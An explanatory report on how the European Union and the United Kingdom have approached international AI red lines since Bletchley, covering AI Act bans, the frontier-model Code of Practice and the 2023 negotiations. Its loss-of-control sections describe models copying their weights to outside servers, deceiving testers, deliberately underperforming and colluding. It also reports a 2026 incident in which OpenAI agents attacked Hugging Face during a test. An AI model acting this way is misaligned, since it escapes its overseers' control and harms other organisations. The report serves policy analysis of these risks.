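# European Union and United Kingdom positions on international AI red lines since the Bletchley summit

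## What red lines are, and who speaks for the EU and the UK

A red line in artificial intelligence (AI) policy is a rule that forbids a use or behaviour of AI, whatever safeguards a developer or user offers. The European Union has one against social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct and treating them worse for a low score. Many scientists want another against AI systems copying themselves to other computers without permission. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on estimating the dangers of AI, traces the idea to the laws of war, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints.

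Governments began discussing limits on the most capable AI systems in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and the UK both took part, and both say that AI needs limits. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans certain uses of AI and places duties, rather than bans, on the makers of the most capable models. The UK set up a state institute to test those models. In late 2026 its Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, began asking the G20 to agree that humans must stay in control of AI.

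### Bans on uses, bans on behaviour, and thresholds

People use "red line" for three kinds of rule. One is a use ban, which restricts what people do with AI. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, makes it unlawful to sell or run a system for social scoring, even though plenty of ordinary software could calculate the scores. Authorities would normally enforce such a ban by penalising violators after the fact (World Economic Forum, 2025).

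A behaviour or capability ban restricts the AI system itself, and it holds even when a user asks for the forbidden act with good intentions. Self-copying is the usual example. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, included "autonomous replication or improvement" in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Punishing someone afterwards would be of little use here, since a system that has escaped human control may be impossible to recall. Supporters therefore want the developer to prove before release that the system will stay inside the line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, compares this to requiring a nuclear plant's operator to show a very low chance of failure before switching the plant on.

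The two bans can cover the same subject, such as surveillance, but bind different people. In the essay's example, a use ban means nobody may deploy AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. A behaviour ban means an AI agent must refuse to track the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asks it to for security. The use ban binds the police force or company, while the behaviour ban binds the developer, who has to build a system that keeps refusing when users try to trick it.

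Red lines can also differ in whether they restrict a model's behaviour or its capabilities. A model that could give expert help with a biological weapon but reliably refused every request would comply with a rule against giving such help but break a rule against having the capability. The difference matters a lot to developers because training a model to refuse is easier than removing the underlying knowledge.

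A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a stated duty applies, such as more testing, tighter security or a halt. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, undertook in its safety framework to "halt further development" of a model with a critical level of offensive cyber ability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in 2025, cite this commitment as a red line already in operation. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying such thresholds, and leading companies promised to set out the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

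Unlike a ban, a threshold allows a developer to continue if its safeguards are good enough. In the strict sense, only a ban is a red line, but many writers also use the phrase for thresholds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described red lines to its participants as a proposal to "trigger large responses from developers or governments at a particular threshold", which is closer to an alarm than a ban.

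Governments and campaigners can therefore easily misunderstand each other. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of rules outside the leading AI powers, found that use bans were the more numerous and more strictly enforceable kind of prohibition, with about half of them in binding law. The international debate on red lines, by contrast, centres on capabilities and on what a developer must prove before a model reaches the market, so a government can have many bans but none of the kind campaigners most want.

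### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known demand for an international agreement is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at a high-level meeting of the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Three organisations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley.

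The campaign's founding text includes both bans and thresholds. It warns of engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation, mass unemployment and a loss of human control, and urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The signatories asked that the agreement build on existing frameworks and on the companies' voluntary commitments, so that every provider of advanced AI would be accountable to "shared thresholds".

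More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, as the organisers reported in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By mid-2026 they counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did a co-founder of OpenAI. Two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, also signed, as Armangau (2025) reported in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*. So did two members of Britain's House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron. All of them signed for themselves, and their signatures did not commit any government or parliament.

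The organisers gave examples of possible red lines but left the list itself to governments, saying that scientists and diplomats should work out its content in talks. Their examples of banned uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and passing an AI system off as a human being. Their examples concerning AI behaviour are self-replication without human authorisation, help with weapons of mass destruction, and any system that its operators cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it. Leaving the list open allowed people who would never have agreed on the same bans to sign the same text, but it also meant that governments received no draft to accept or reject.

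The organisers then held six workshops in five countries, with participants from the EU and the UK among others. They report that the same six areas came up each time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- the safety of children

This is the campaign's own account of meetings it convened, so it is modest evidence of what states in general would accept. The six do not include mass surveillance, one of the campaign's examples.

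To enforce the red lines, the organisers proposed a treaty, national laws to implement it, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Their timetable was more cautious than the wording of the call. By the end of 2026 they hoped only to see treaty negotiations started, either by a UN General Assembly resolution inviting them or by a joint statement from willing ministers.

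Even that start had not come by the autumn. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still asking states to agree on international red lines, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to put safeguards in place within a year, according to *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026).

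### Who can take a position for the European Union

An EU answer to a demand like this one involves several institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and negotiates with other countries, but under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it needs authorisation from the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, to open treaty talks. The Council may also give the negotiators instructions, and it decides whether the EU signs and concludes the treaty. The European Parliament must consent to treaties in the fields where it makes law together with the Council.

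That shared lawmaking produced the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the Parliament and the Council amended and adopted. The Commission's AI Office now supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and run today's chatbots. The Parliament also passes resolutions on its own initiative, which carry political weight but no legal force. Even if a large majority of its members calls for a ban on some kind of AI, the law stays the same until the Commission proposes a change and both the Parliament and the Council adopt it.

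Political declarations are looser, and anyone of sufficient rank can endorse them. When Finland and Norway launched a call for the control of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) in September 2026, the Commission's President, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed it. The leaders or senior officials of Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain did so separately, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Her endorsement did not count as an endorsement by any member state.

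EU member states keep most of the power over defence. National security remains their sole responsibility under the EU treaties, a common foreign policy position normally needs all 27 to agree, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Before the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, seven countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Austria, Belgium and Ireland did so as individual states, alongside Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

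### Who can take a position for the United Kingdom

The British government needs far fewer people's agreement. Ministers negotiate and sign treaties under powers inherited from the Crown. Since 2010 they have had to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it, but cannot amend the text. Parliament must agree when a treaty requires a change in domestic law. The AI summits have so far produced political declarations, which do not have to go through this procedure.

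Parliament exerts influence mostly by applying pressure through debates, amendments to bills and questions in committee. On 30 November 2026 the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the Commons' other committees, questioned Burnham for the first time since he took office in July. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, he told them that he had at first needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He also read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, whose experts feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

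On the same day, the Prime Minister set out the British position that nations should "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, as his office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. MPs could question him about the plan, but he did not need their vote to announce it. He or a successor could therefore change the British position quickly, whereas the EU's bans are in legislation and would take a long negotiation to undo.

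The EU and the UK also have different standing in international bodies. The UK is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Its Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, said there in September 2026 that protecting the public from AI could not be left to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The EU has no seat on the Council, and France's foreign minister spoke at the same meeting for France. The EU also has no vote in the General Assembly, where the Global Call's organisers hoped for a resolution. But it is a full member of the G20, so any Manchester Compact would need its agreement as well as that of France, Germany and Italy.

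### Main events, November 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU commit themselves to identifying risk thresholds for frontier AI.
- September 2024: The EU and the UK sign the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.
- February 2025: The EU's bans on certain AI uses begin to apply.
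- February 2025: The UK and the United States decline to sign the Paris summit declaration, which 61 countries sign, according to Aktuálně.cz, a Czech news site.
- September 2025: Campaigners launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines in New York.
- September 2026: Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
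- 9 November 2026: Burnham joins a remote meeting on AI security that the French President, Emmanuel Macron, convened, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).
- 21 November 2026: States in Geneva extend the talks on autonomous weapons by two years without committing themselves to binding limits.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham calls for a G20 agreement that humans keep control of AI.
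- December 2026: The UK is due to take over the G20 presidency in Miami, and the Global Call's deadline falls at the end of the month.

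## The uses the EU bans, and its reasons

The EU's red lines are in Article 5 of the AI Act. The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more from 2 December 2026. Most of the bans forbid supplying a system in the EU, putting it into service, or using it, so they bind both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that providers based outside the EU must also comply if they supply the EU market.

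A practice is unlawful only if it meets every condition of a ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain, with examples, how the Commission interprets those conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

### Manipulation, scoring and biometric bans

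The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended these effects. The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot that encourages users to exercise without resting or drinking water, so that some suffer heart attacks. Ordinary persuasion, such as an advertisement that makes an open appeal, remains lawful.

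A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, and distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no hidden technique. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards children for completing increasingly dangerous challenges.

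The EU bans social scoring if it draws on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics over a period of time and leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A welfare office would break the rule if it estimated the risk of benefit fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or from posts on social media. A bank may still base a credit score on relevant financial records. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only scoring by public authorities, but the final ban also applies to companies.

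The Act also forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The example in the guidelines is using a person's age, nationality, address and type of car to predict terrorism. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places, such as the streets where burglaries are likely, generally fall outside the ban too. The word "solely" leaves police considerable room, since a system that also uses real evidence may be lawful.

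The EU bans building or expanding facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage. The American company Clearview AI built its face search engine this way. The ban has no exceptions, although collecting pictures of one particular person does not count as indiscriminate.

Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not track its staff's anger through their webcams, but the ban does not cover analysing its customers' moods. Under the Act, physical states such as pain or tiredness do not count as emotions, so a system that detects a drowsy pilot is lawful.

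The EU also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban would apply, for example, to guessing social media users' politics from their photographs in order to send them political messages. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including by the police.

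### Live facial recognition by the police, step by step

Article 5 generally bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. This covers connecting the cameras in a railway station to a facial recognition system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as they walk past. Unlocking a phone with one's face is different, because the phone only checks whether the user is its owner.

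The police would first need a national law that permits the search, because Article 5 does not authorise any force directly. Each member state decides whether to allow live facial recognition and for which of the permitted purposes, and its rules may be stricter than the EU's. In a country without such a law, the police cannot use any of the exceptions to the ban.

The search must also be strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

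- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

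The EU AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition in a train station to search for a kidnapped child, but not for known pickpockets, because ordinary theft is not among the 16 crimes whose suspects they may search for this way.

Before switching the system on, the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They must also limit the search to a particular time, place and set of people. The watchlist could include the child and a suspected kidnapper, but not everyone with an outstanding warrant.

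A court or an independent administrative authority must then approve the search, based on objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the police may start at once, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

The police cannot base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, such as an arrest, solely on a match from the system. They must also notify the national data protection authority and the national authority that enforces the AI Act of each use, and both authorities report to the Commission every year.

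Police may use live facial recognition once they have met the conditions, so the ban is not a red line in the strict sense. It covers only use by or for law enforcement, and a supermarket that scans its customers' faces for known shoplifters has to comply with data protection law instead. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from parts of EU cooperation on policing, so some of these rules may not bind their police.

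### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The two newest bans followed a scandal in early 2026. Users of Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, had altered photographs of real adults and children to make them appear undressed, according to Digi24's *Interdicție la nivelul UE pentru imaginile sexuale generate fără consimțământ cu AI*. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus had contained no such ban. The Council introduced one in March 2026 and the Parliament drafted its own, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Ireland supported a new ban, but Finland objected that such additions would delay the rest of the law.

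One ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The final wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes edits that do not make an existing picture more revealing or explicit. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which give the legislators' reasons, also exclude cartoonish pictures and, in emergencies, medical images of patients who cannot consent.

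The other ban covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence. Police may still generate such material for an investigation, and testers may check whether a system produces it, where national law gives them a defence.

A provider can break either ban by supplying a system intended for making the material. It can also do so by supplying a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. Deployers break either ban only if they use a system in order to make the material, so accidental production does not count.

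This second route makes the new bans unlike the older ones. A company that offers a general image generator can comply by adding good enough safeguards, so the ban works more like a safety duty for that company. It also comes close to a behaviour ban, since compliance depends on what the system does when a user asks for a forbidden image. But it does not limit what a developer may build, and the recitals state that providers should remain free to develop the technical ability to generate and edit images.

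### Why the EU chose bans

The EU holds that some uses of AI violate people's dignity and rights however carefully an organisation manages them. The AI Act's recitals describe manipulation, exploitation and social control as contrary to human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. The Bundesnetzagentur says such practices "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". Elsewhere the Act often leaves companies and authorities to assess and reduce risks. For the banned uses, the legislators made that judgement in advance, as *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on Article 5, points out.

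The recitals also give reasons for particular bans. Predicting crime from someone's profile conflicts with the presumption of innocence, because people should answer for what they actually did. The scientific basis for reading emotions from faces and voices is doubtful, and workers and pupils have little power to refuse. Live facial recognition can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining protests.

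Most of these objections would remain even if the technology improved. A perfectly accurate social score would still punish people in one part of life for their conduct in another. The civil society group Global Partners Digital reasons similarly in *Drawing the Line* (2026), its case for international red lines. The paper distinguishes harms that better design can reduce from those inherent in a system's purpose, for which "no safeguard is sufficient".

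The EU's other, practical argument is that legislators can define a banned use in writing and authorities can check whether anyone is engaging in it. An inspector can find out whether an employer analyses its workers' faces without establishing everything the software could do. One of the legislators' reasons for the 2026 bans was to make clear to providers and deployers what they must do.

This practical argument is stronger for some bans than for others. Investigators can establish fairly easily whether a company scraped faces from the internet. Unlawful manipulation is harder to prove, because they would have to show that a system impaired people's judgement, changed their decisions and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission took well over 100 pages to explain the original eight bans.

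### Military, defence and national security uses

The AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that this exclusion extends to the bans. An intelligence service could therefore use live facial recognition without following the steps that bind the police, although human rights law and national law would still limit that use. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the work rather than who does it, so a private contractor working only for an army also falls outside the Act.

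The recitals justify the exclusion partly on the ground that national security is the sole responsibility of member states. They also describe public international law as the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. Because of the exclusion, the EU's list of bans contains no rule on autonomous weapons.

The exclusion has limits. If an intelligence service lends its system to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use. The Act also covers products that a company sells for both security and civilian purposes. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted national security fairly narrowly, as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Governments cannot exempt everyday policing by calling it national security, although outsiders may struggle to find out what a secret service is doing.

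### Fines and enforcement

Breaking Article 5 carries the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The limit for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two figures. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a police force that broke the rules on facial recognition might not be fined.

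On 2 August 2025, six months after the first bans took effect, authorities gained the power to impose fines. National regulators and the AI Office share enforcement, and the office's remit includes systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. People and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

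About a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action. The think tank also found that responsibility was split among several national authorities, each enforcing particular bans. Companies may already have withdrawn unlawful products, but without enforcement cases the bans remain largely untested.

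On 2 December 2026, the day the newest bans took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were preventing the spread of "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. It made the request under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one that appeared to have gone was subject to Estonian law.

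Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who had herself been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the Commission would "not hesitate" to hold providers to account if they did too little. A count on the first day is a poor test of a new law, but it shows that the owners had not taken their sites down in advance, even though legislators had adopted the ban in July.

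### Do the exceptions hollow out the bans?

The sharpest dispute has been over live facial recognition. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public places. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live recognition without exceptions. Member governments wanted exceptions for serious crime and terrorism, and the final law includes them. Opponents argue that even a narrow exception requires police to have cameras and software in place, and that governments can later widen it. The governments answer in the law's recitals that the permitted cases are few and narrowly defined, and that the public interest in them outweighs the risks.

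Another objection is that the ban covers only live recognition. Searching recorded footage is a "high-risk" use, for which legislators have postponed the Act's duties. A police force could therefore film a demonstration and identify the people in it afterwards. The Act partly addresses this by counting recognition after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not set an exact time limit.

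Hungary's case shows why the distinction between live and later recognition matters. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, a measure aimed at Pride marches. Attendance was a minor offence punishable by a fine, not one of the 16 serious crimes on the list. Live recognition would have been very hard to reconcile with Article 5, but it was less clear whether the article prohibited police from taking photographs and comparing them with a database later.

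*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that even after the Omnibus, companies may still export AI systems that are prohibited in the EU. EDRi also contends that legislators rushed the 2026 bans through the wrong procedure, since Article 112 of the Act already provided for a regular review of the list of prohibited uses. In the recitals to the amending law, the legislators answer that the spread of nudification apps had created an "urgent need" for an explicit ban.

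## Why the EU regulates frontier models without banning any capability

None of the ten bans in Article 5 of the AI Act concerns what an AI model can do. A company may sell a model in the EU that could help someone design a virus or break into a power grid, provided it has assessed those dangers and reduced them to a level it can justify. These requirements are in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The chapter's strictest duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models.

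The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or the harm they could do to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on these models.

### Which models the stricter rules cover

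A model belongs in this category if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because abilities are hard to measure, Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers) to train it. The European Commission has estimated that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimated that only 5 to 15 companies worldwide had such models.

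Computing power has a practical advantage over tests of ability because a developer can calculate it in advance. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. For example, it could designate a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly too few for the presumption, if the model turned out to be as capable as the leading ones. It can also change the threshold, for instance when better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. Developers who let anyone download their models free of charge are exempt from some of the Act's other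 duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they must still meet the duties for models that are above the threshold or designated by the Commission.

### What providers must do

Article 55 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of these models to test them, including by deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the models and the computers they run on against attack. The article does not prohibit any capability or set a level of risk at which a provider must stop.

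The detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary and is not conclusive proof of compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must convince the Commission that it meets them in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

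Under the Code, each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. It must divide each major risk into tiers, explain which tiers it would accept and with what safeguards, and then keep to the limits it has set.

### How the Code deals with loss of control

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is one of four risks that every signatory must examine, along with large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Commissioner Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in August 2026 that the EU considers loss of control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026).

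A developer might build a model that can write and run software for many hours without supervision. Before release, the developer writes a safety framework explaining how it will judge risks and respond to them. It must also estimate when its models will reach a more dangerous tier than any so far. The developer must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five working days of approving it internally.

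The developer next works out how it could lose control of this particular model. In one scenario, the model copies its parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the company's network to an outside server and continues running there. Under the Code, developers must consider both whether a model can do this and whether it tends to. For example, they must look for signs that it deceives people, resists changes to its goals or colludes with other AI systems.

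The developer must then test the model. Because a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, the Code requires methods that make this less likely. Under the Code, testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early for qualified testers and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

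The developer uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate" or "critical". The developer then compares the model with its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Our imaginary developer might place a model that can find weaknesses in its test environment in a low tier, one that can escape with human help in a higher tier, and one that can escape and survive unaided in the highest. Another company could define its tiers differently, but each must justify its choice and leave a safety margin.

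Signatories promise to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, or expects it to become so soon, it has to add safeguards, such as better isolation or closer monitoring, and then repeat the assessment. It might also have to delay the release or withdraw a model already on sale.

By the time of release, the developer must send the AI Office a report explaining why it decided to release the model and what would change that decision. The developer can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them. The AI Office can question the report, but the developer does not need its approval to start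 selling the model.

If the model later copied itself out of the company's systems or attacked someone else's, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death. The developer must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

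The Code therefore contains a duty to stop, which Article 55 does not spell out. But each company decides where that duty begins, and can lift it with the right safeguards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published two days after the Code, predicted that it would move companies towards safer practices. This is plausible because companies now have to explain their decisions to a regulator. But the Code does not give the EU a common limit, since two companies could honestly assess the same ability and reach opposite decisions.

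### The 2023 negotiations over foundation models

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme, because people could use it for both tasks.

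In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position with binding duties for "foundation models", large models that other companies build products on. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and register their models in an EU database. Spain, then chairing the Council, later explored a compromise with stricter rules for only the most powerful models.

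At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's officials walked out. The three governments then circulated a joint paper, which Reuters reported on 18 November. They argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology as such, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. The EU would have imposed no penalties at first but could have introduced them later if companies broke the codes.

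Industrial policy was part of the reason. Mistral AI had been founded in Paris that spring, and Germany had high hopes for Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg. Both companies lobbied against strict rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral. Supporters of binding duties answered that self-regulation would leave smaller firms with most of the burden. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or correct the model's faults, but it would have carried most of the legal responsibility.

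The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The Parliament got binding duties backed by fines, while the three governments secured a limit on the heavier duties, which apply only to models above the computing threshold, and codes of practice as the main way to comply. Emmanuel Macron still complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, but member states approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

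The two sides disagreed about whether developers should have any binding duties, and the Parliament, which wanted them, won on that question. Neither side had asked for a ban on any capability.

### Four reasons for having no capability ban

No institution proposed such a ban, so the legislators never had to argue against one. The reasons can still be inferred from the joint paper, the structure of the Act and later explanations.

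**A general model has no fixed purpose.** The Article 5 bans all cover things a person or company does with AI, such as scoring citizens. A model's knowledge of microbiology could help a terrorist or a vaccine researcher, and removing it would affect both, so the Code encourages safeguards that reduce biological dangers without unduly weakening useful medical abilities. This argument is strong against a ban on knowledge that people could misuse, but weaker for loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, though no customer had asked them to. It is also hard to see why a legitimate customer would want a model that can prevent its owners from shutting it down.

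**Thresholds were hard to define.** The computing power used in training is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A ban on all models above 10²⁵ operations would have outlawed many harmless products while missing smaller, specialised models that could be dangerous. Tests for particular dangers were new in 2023 and can still mislead, so the Code includes precautions against models underperforming on them. Critics can reply that the Code already requires every signatory to define measurable tiers for loss of control, and that if OpenAI and Google can each define one, the AI Office could define one for both. A company can revise a tier much faster than the EU can amend a law, but legislators could have given the Commission power to update a common tier, as they did for the computing threshold. Whether anyone could reliably test such a limit is a separate technical question.

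**In 2023 the evidence for the worst dangers was limited.** It consisted mostly of predictions on which leading scientists openly disagreed, and EU law requires restrictions to be proportionate to their aim. But waiting for proof is a poor policy if the first clear case might be irreversible. EU law also recognises the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before the science is complete, and the Code invokes it for systemic risks. The attacks of summer 2026 added to the evidence by showing that agents could get out of test environments and break into other organisations' systems. They support better containment more than a ban on hacking ability, which security teams also need to find weaknesses before criminals do.

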